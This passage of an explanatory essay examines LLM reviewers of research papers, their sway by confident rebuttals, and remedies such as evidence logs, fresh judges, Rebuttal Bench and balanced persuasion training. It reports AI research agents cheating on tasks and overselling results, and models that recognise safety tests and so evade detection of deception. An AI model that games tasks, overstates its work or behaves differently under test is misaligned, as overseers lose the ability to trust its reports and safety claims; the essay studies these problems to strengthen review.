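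Neither example involves complete papers with experiments, so neither shows how much overclaiming this kind of training would cause in research. A reward that depended on results in the agents' files would also be harder to earn with words alone.

### What limits overselling

Human reviewers have long faced optimistic abstracts from authors with the same incentives, and science has managed to function even though human review is far from reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. A weak paper can therefore get in by luck if its authors submit it often enough.

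Reputation is one reason authors don't exaggerate as much as the simple payoff suggests. A researcher who publishes for decades may lose several times as much from one exposed overclaim (*L*) as a single acceptance is worth (*V*). Reputation is a weaker restraint on papers that nobody reads closely, and weaker still on AI-written ones. According to Kong and colleagues, one early system produced complete papers for about $15 each. If a poor paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, 100 of them would cost $1,500 and yield about five acceptances. The developer could announce those five and not mention the rest.

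Replication catches errors that reviewers miss, especially in results that others want to build on. If HalfLabel seemed to halve the cost of labelling, other teams would try it on X-rays within weeks and find out whether it worked. But the conference would already have made its decision by then, and nobody tries to repeat most papers.

Checking may also become practical before acceptance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers in a paper to the experiments behind them without using a language model. It could certify only about a quarter of the numbers, but human annotators agreed with it on 78 of the 85 it did certify. Searching the files for a matching number would have been too lenient, because it accepted between 87% and 95% of numbers taken from the wrong experiment. A failed check is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since most of the numbers the program couldn't certify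 were properly supported.

Where checks like this are possible, an LLM reviewer could make overselling harder than it is now, because it could apply them to every paper, while NeurIPS doesn't expect human reviewers to verify every line. The clearest new danger is that authors can have the same LLM reviewer score as many drafts as they like before they submit, which they can't do with a human reviewer.

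### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including when nobody is watching. If AI systems do more of this research and other AI systems review it, overselling could lead developers to trust a safety method that doesn't work. All three limits are also weaker here.

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method stops models from deceiving their users, and its tests find no deception. The tests would find none if the method worked, but also if the model had learned to recognise them. Another team that repeats the tests will get the same result, and a reviewer with every file will find that the numbers are correct, but neither will have checked whether the results support the claim.

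Some alignment problems have versions that researchers can score. In *weak-to-strong* experiments, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how well the stronger model does. But nobody will have those answers when people have to supervise such systems, and researchers can report an accurate score and still overstate what it means for future systems.

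Even the measurable part is open to cheating. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find the exact commands research agents had used to cheat on their tasks, one of which was a weak-to-strong problem. They used 169 records of agents' work, typically more than a million characters long, and had planted the cheating in 128 of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of only 65 out of 100. In preliminary tests, however, the agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

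Late discovery also weakens deterrence. If reviewers and other researchers had only a 2% chance of exposing a false safety claim before it influenced a decision, the penalty would have to be more than 6.5 times the value of acceptance to deter an overclaim that raises the chance of acceptance by 13 points. A well-known laboratory might lose that much in reputation, but it may also gain far more than a publication from a paper concluding that its model is safe.

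One of the two questions Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents came from this area. It concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The expert who reviewed the agent's paper objected that the agent had measured personality traits in a "weak and potentially circular" way, so the numbers might not have reflected the traits at all. The agent's own LLM reviewer had raised much the same problem, but it listed its most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

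## Making a language-model reviewer harder to sway, and testing it

The strict prompt made LLM reviewers harsher without consistently making them less sensitive to wording. Other remedies change the procedure so that the model has to find something in the paper or the reply before it praises HalfLabel or raises its score. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on rebuttals.

### Tying each judgment to logged evidence

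An ordinary LLM reviewer reads the whole paper and then writes its review. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) instead have the model open one section or table at a time and keep a log. At each step, the model receives the table of contents, the log and the latest passage, then updates the log and chooses what to read next. A typical review takes about 20 steps.

The log lists the authors' claims and marks each one as to be verified, supported, weak or invalid. It also contains open questions and notes. Every strength and weakness in the review must cite entries in the log, or the program rejects the review. For example, the model should log HalfLabel's claim about "any kind of image", find that the experiments use only photographs, change the claim's status to weak and cite that entry when it lists the weakness in the review.

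To see whether this helps, the researchers used 115 of the papers in which Dycke and Gurevych had planted faulty reasoning. An error counted as found if the review listed it as a weakness. ProReviewer, which runs on a small 8-billion-parameter model, found 27% of the errors. The next best system found 21% with a model about 50 times larger. A fairer comparison is with a system the researchers rebuilt on the same small model, with the same training stages and rewards but a different way of reading the paper. It found 17%.

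The procedure probably helps, but the reviewer still missed almost three quarters of the errors. Fang and colleagues examined 50 misses of each kind. When the error was in a result, about half the misses happened because the model didn't compare a number with the table or figure it came from. It could mark a claimed improvement as supported when the altered table no longer showed one. A model can still take claims at face value when it fills in a log.

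The reviews reported 27% of the errors in conclusions. In 44% of the misses, the problem appeared in the log, but the review listed other weaknesses. If the sample is typical, an area chair who read the logs as well as the reviews could have found about 59% of these errors.

Two people also audited 120 points from the reviews of 30 papers. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper. Some of the unfaithful entries gave a number from the wrong row of a table, and others credited the authors with an explanation they never gave. A citation shows which log entry a criticism came from, but someone still has to check that entry against the paper.

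The extra reading is cheap with a model this small. A review costs about $0.007, compared with $0.001 to $0.003 for simpler systems, so reviewing every ICML 2026 submission once would cost about $170. A frontier model would cost far more, and the detection test doesn't show how much a log would help it. ProReviewer also can't see figures.

The tests did not cover reworded papers or rebuttals. In principle, a conference could require the model to name the log entry that a reply changes before raising a score. The reply that HalfLabel is "general by design" would change no log entry unless the model counted the authors' assertion as support.

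### Giving the dispute to a fresh judge

Another option is to take the decision away from the model that wrote the review. A program would pair each objection with the authors' answer and give both, along with the relevant parts of the paper, to a model that has not already given a verdict. That model would decide which position those parts support. It should do this twice, with the two positions in opposite orders, in case it favours whichever comes last.

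The case for this comes from the multiple-choice experiment by Kim and Khashabi, in which models gave up fewer right answers when they compared two positions than when a user challenged them, but also corrected fewer wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer's objections are right 70% of the time. At the rates in that experiment, and ignoring switches to a third answer, 100 challenges would leave it with about 12 fewer right verdicts if they came in conversation, and about 5 fewer if it compared the two positions instead.

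Those models were also comparing their own answers with another model's, so the experiment didn't test an independent judge. A plausible defence could also sway a fresh judge. Cai and colleagues' multimodal judges became more lenient when an answer came with a justification, even though nobody had challenged an earlier verdict of theirs. The procedure needs only two short rulings for each objection.

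### Ruling on each objection separately

A rebuttal can answer four minor objections well and avoid the one that matters. If the model then gives only a single new score, the four good answers may make up for the missing one. Having the model judge each objection separately would show which one was left unanswered.

Rebuttal Bench, which Li, Jin and colleagues published in October 2026 as part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, tests whether models can make such rulings. Each task contains reviewers' comments on a real paper and the authors' reply. The model must break the comments into separate concerns and assign one of four labels to each. The table applies the labels to the objection that HalfLabel's experiments used only photographs.

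| Label | Meaning | Possible reply from HalfLabel's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The evidence fully meets the request | Good results on the other kinds of image the reviewer asked for |
| Partially resolved | Relevant evidence leaves a key part open, or a weaker test replaces the requested one | Results on a third collection of photographs |
| Not resolved | The authors ignore the request, decline it without good reason or promise to meet it later | "We will test X-rays in future work" |
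| Deflected | The reply is fluent and polite but brings no new evidence or concrete change | "The method is general by design" |

The model must also quote the evidence, name any evasive tactic and describe what would close the remaining gap. It must not treat a reviewer's satisfaction as proof that a concern is resolved. In one task, a reviewer of a neuroscience paper asked for precise anatomical localisation, evidence about fine movement, and recordings from muscles and single neurons in alert mice. The authors offered a different kind of anatomical mapping, and the reviewer said they were satisfied. The reference answer still labels two of the concerns partially resolved and the third not resolved.

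That rule stops a model from copying a reviewer who gave in, but it also raises a doubt about the labels, because the reviewer was an expert and may have had good reason to accept the substitute. An AI agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks and reference answers, and the same model judged their quality and graded the solutions.

The agent made two versions of the benchmark, one from a single sentence of human direction and the other from detailed instructions and chosen source material. Each has ten tasks.

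| Model | Score, brief direction | Score, detailed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 81.0 | 39.1 |

These scores, out of 100, combine several criteria, so Opus 5's 65.9 isn't the percentage of labels it assigned correctly. The procedure also selected the valid version on which Muse Spark scored lowest, which makes Muse Spark's scores lower than they would be on a random set of tasks. Opus 5 and Nemotron didn't influence the selection. Their lower scores on the second version suggest that judging rebuttals is hard even for a strong model, though mistakes in the reference answers may account for some of the lost points.

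The benchmark doesn't compare separate rulings with a single overall verdict, so it can't show that separate rulings make a reviewer harder to sway. A conference would also need a rule for turning labels into a score. Counting resolved concerns would reward authors for answering the easy ones. A safer rule would have the reviewer mark the decisive objections in the first review and change the score only after the authors have resolved them.

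### Combining several reviewers

Sahu and colleagues compared several ways of combining the personas in ReviewerToo. The table shows how often each method's verdict matched ICLR's decision to accept or reject.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single persona | 71.9% |
| Average of all personas | 64.8% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% |
| Meta-review of all personas | 81.8% |

The model that wrote the meta-reviews checked the reviewers' factual claims against the paper and a summary of related work, and discarded those it couldn't support, rather than just counting votes. This check may explain much of its lead. Adding opinions doesn't always help. A meta-review of the three best personas was right 74.8% of the time, but accuracy fell to 61.2% when the researchers added a group of basic personas.

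These figures measure agreement with decisions, not resistance to authors. A panel resists an empty rebuttal only if most of its members do. Suppose three reviewers each give way with probability *p*, independently of one another. A majority gives way with probability

3p² − 2p³

If *p* is 0.3, the majority gives way about 22% of the time, so voting helps. Wang and colleagues gave two shares for papers whose scores rose after an empty rebuttal, and the lower was 81%. If *p* is 0.81, the majority gives way about 91% of the time, so voting makes a weakness this common worse.

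LLM reviewers are also unlikely to fail independently. All the personas ran on one model, and the three personas that researchers tested with rebuttals all became less accurate. Using models from different developers should help where their biases differ. But all five reviewers in the rhetoric study scored assertive novelty claims above cautious ones, and averaging scores can't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. The cost grows with the number of reviewers, though it remains small compared with human review.

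### Recording how the score changes

Wang and colleagues propose two defences, neither of which they tested. The first is to keep a record of the whole discussion. After each exchange, the system would note changes in the scores, the weight given to each criterion and how favourable the assessment is. If the total drift from the first review passed a threshold, a person would take over. The second is to add some randomness to the model's responses, so that authors find it harder to learn which arguments work.

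Keeping a record would take little effort and would help anyone investigating a complaint. The threshold is harder to set. Empty rebuttals raised scores by only about half a point on average in their own experiment, so a limit of one point would miss many of the unwarranted changes. It would also send the best replies to a person, since good X-ray results should raise HalfLabel's score by more than a point. On ICLR's 2026 form, where the smallest change near the acceptance threshold is two points, the limit would flag every change.

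Recording the reason for each change along with its size would be more useful than recording the size alone. The model could name the new result or passage that led to each change, and people could look first at changes for which it named neither. With randomness, authors with a sound reply would sometimes lose out by chance.

### Running the code

Running the authors' code is the most direct protection against persuasion, because a program's output doesn't depend on how confidently they describe it. How much the reviewer can check this way depends on what it runs.

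Suppose HalfLabel releases its trained classifier. Running it on the photographs might take minutes and would confirm the accuracy in the results table, but it wouldn't show that the method needs half as many labels. To test that, the reviewer would have to train the classifier again and train a rival for comparison. Neither test would show whether the method works on X-rays. For that, the reviewer needs X-rays that the authors didn't choose.

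If retraining cost $200 a paper, ICML would have spent about $4.9 million on its 2026 submissions. It could save most of that by retraining only for borderline papers whose decision depends on a disputed result. The authors would have to supply working code and data, and the conference would have to run untrusted code safely.

Some evidence suggests that seeing more than the manuscript changes the scores reviewers give. When reviewers of agent-written papers could inspect the agents' files, scores dropped sharply. But no study described here both lets an LLM reviewer rerun a disputed experiment during a rebuttal and measures whether its final scores improve.

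### When resistance becomes stubbornness

The main objection to these measures is that a reviewer can become harder to sway by ignoring what authors say. ReviewerToo's "critical" persona, instructed to lean towards rejection, matched ICLR's decisions only 53.6% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected every paper in the sample.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) tested this objection on questions with right and wrong answers. The researchers trained some models only to resist bad persuasion, some only to accept good persuasion and some to do both, then tested them all on cases in which the persuader was right half the time. Models trained only to resist became better at keeping right answers but lost much of their ability to accept corrections. Training only for acceptance generally had the opposite effect. Training for both gave the best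 overall accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that a reviewer's first verdicts are right on 70 of 100 papers, and the authors challenge all 100 verdicts.

| Training | Wrong verdicts corrected (of 30) | Right verdicts abandoned (of 70) | Right verdicts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 28 | 60 |
| Resist only | 6 | 7 | 69 |
| Balanced | 18 | 7 | 81 |

Training a reviewer only to resist persuasion prevents most of the damage from rebuttals, but its judgments end up about as good as they were before the rebuttals. Rebuttals improve its judgments only with balanced training, which also teaches it to accept good arguments.

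The study also paired a strong model with a weaker one for discussion. After balanced training, the team did well whichever model spoke first, whereas without it their accuracy depended on the order. That could matter for rebuttals, where the authors always speak second.

The models were from the now-old Llama 3.1 generation, and answers to questions are much easier to score than reviews. To train a reviewer this way, developers would need many reliably labeled rebuttals. ICLR's public discussions show which scores rose, but reviewers also change scores to agree with one another, and a model trained on those changes would learn to do the same. A conference that rents a commercial model may not be able to retrain it.

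For the other remedies, the evidence on stubbornness is thin.

| Remedy | Evidence on both good and bad replies |
|---|---|
| Logged evidence | None, because the tests had no rebuttals |
| Fresh judge | Multiple-choice questions only, where it also reduced valid corrections |
| Separate rulings | Rebuttal Bench penalises too much trust and too little, but has no overall verdict for comparison |
| Several reviewers | None for the combined verdicts |
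| Recording score changes | None |
| Running code | None during a rebuttal |

### A test with both kinds of criticism

A test for stubbornness needs both replies that should change the score and replies that should not. The experimenter also needs to know which criticisms are valid. HalfLabel can supply both valid and mistaken criticisms. It is true that the authors tested only photographs, but the objection that they never compared their method with the strongest rival is mistaken, because the comparison is in the appendix.

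The experimenter gives the model one of these objections as its own earlier review, with a score of 4. The experimenter then either asks for a second look at the paper with no reply from the authors, adds a confident reply without evidence, or adds a reply with evidence. The evidence is good results on other kinds of image for the valid objection and the relevant page of the appendix for the mistaken one.

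Suppose the experimenter does this with 100 papers in each condition, and the model either keeps the 4 or raises it to 6. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of the 100 scores each of two reviewers raised in each condition.

| Criticism | What the model receives | Right response | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Request for a second look | Keep the 4 | 5 | 42 |
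| Valid | Reply without evidence | Keep the 4 | 5 | 50 |
| Valid | Reply with evidence | Raise to 6 | 90 | 51 |
| Mistaken | Request for a second look | Raise to 6 if it finds the comparison | 15 | 42 |
| Mistaken | Reply without evidence | Raise to 6 if it finds the comparison | 15 | 49 |
| Mistaken | Reply with evidence | Raise to 6 | 90 | 50 |

Across the four conditions with a reply, both reviewers raised half their scores, so each has an average change of +1.0 point. Conference organizers who looked only at that average would think the two reviewers were equally easy to sway.

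Averaged over the two kinds of criticism, A was 80 percentage points more likely to raise a score after a reply with evidence than after an empty one. For B the difference was 1 point, so it did about as well as chance at telling evidence from an empty reply.

B raised 42% of its scores on a second look without any rebuttal, and an empty reply added only 7.5 percentage points. The second look therefore explains most of B's score increases, and removing confident language from rebuttals would do little to reduce them. The rebuttal experiment by Wang and colleagues lacked this no-rebuttal control.

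A third reviewer, C, never changes a score, even when given evidence, so it is as useless as B for authors who have a good answer. An experiment that used only empty replies would still rank C first, ahead of A, because C would raise no scores.

Detecting small effects takes more than 100 papers per condition. With 100, an 80-point difference is unmistakable, but the 7.5 points that insistence added for B could easily be chance. A gap of that size would need about 350 scores per condition to reach twice its standard error. Using the same papers in every condition would help.

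The replies with and without evidence should have the same tone and similar length, or the test can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of wording. Each review should contain one decisive objection, since a reviewer with three others left is right to keep its score of 4 after the authors answer one. The files must not give away the answer. In Li, Jin and colleagues' project, a draft benchmark failed a quality check because notes in the evidence files stated what the authors had not provided, and the models scored near the maximum.

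In a further condition, the authors could cite an appendix page that doesn't contain the comparison. This would catch a reviewer that has learned only what evidence looks like and raises its score for any page number. Such a reviewer would match A in the table above but fail this condition.

The same test can show whether a remedy works. Suppose a fresh judge replaces B, and the number of scores raised after empty replies to valid objections falls from 50 to 20. If the number raised after replies with evidence also falls, from 51 to 21, the new judge is just less willing to change scores. If that number rises to 80 instead, the new judge is distinguishing replies with evidence from empty ones.
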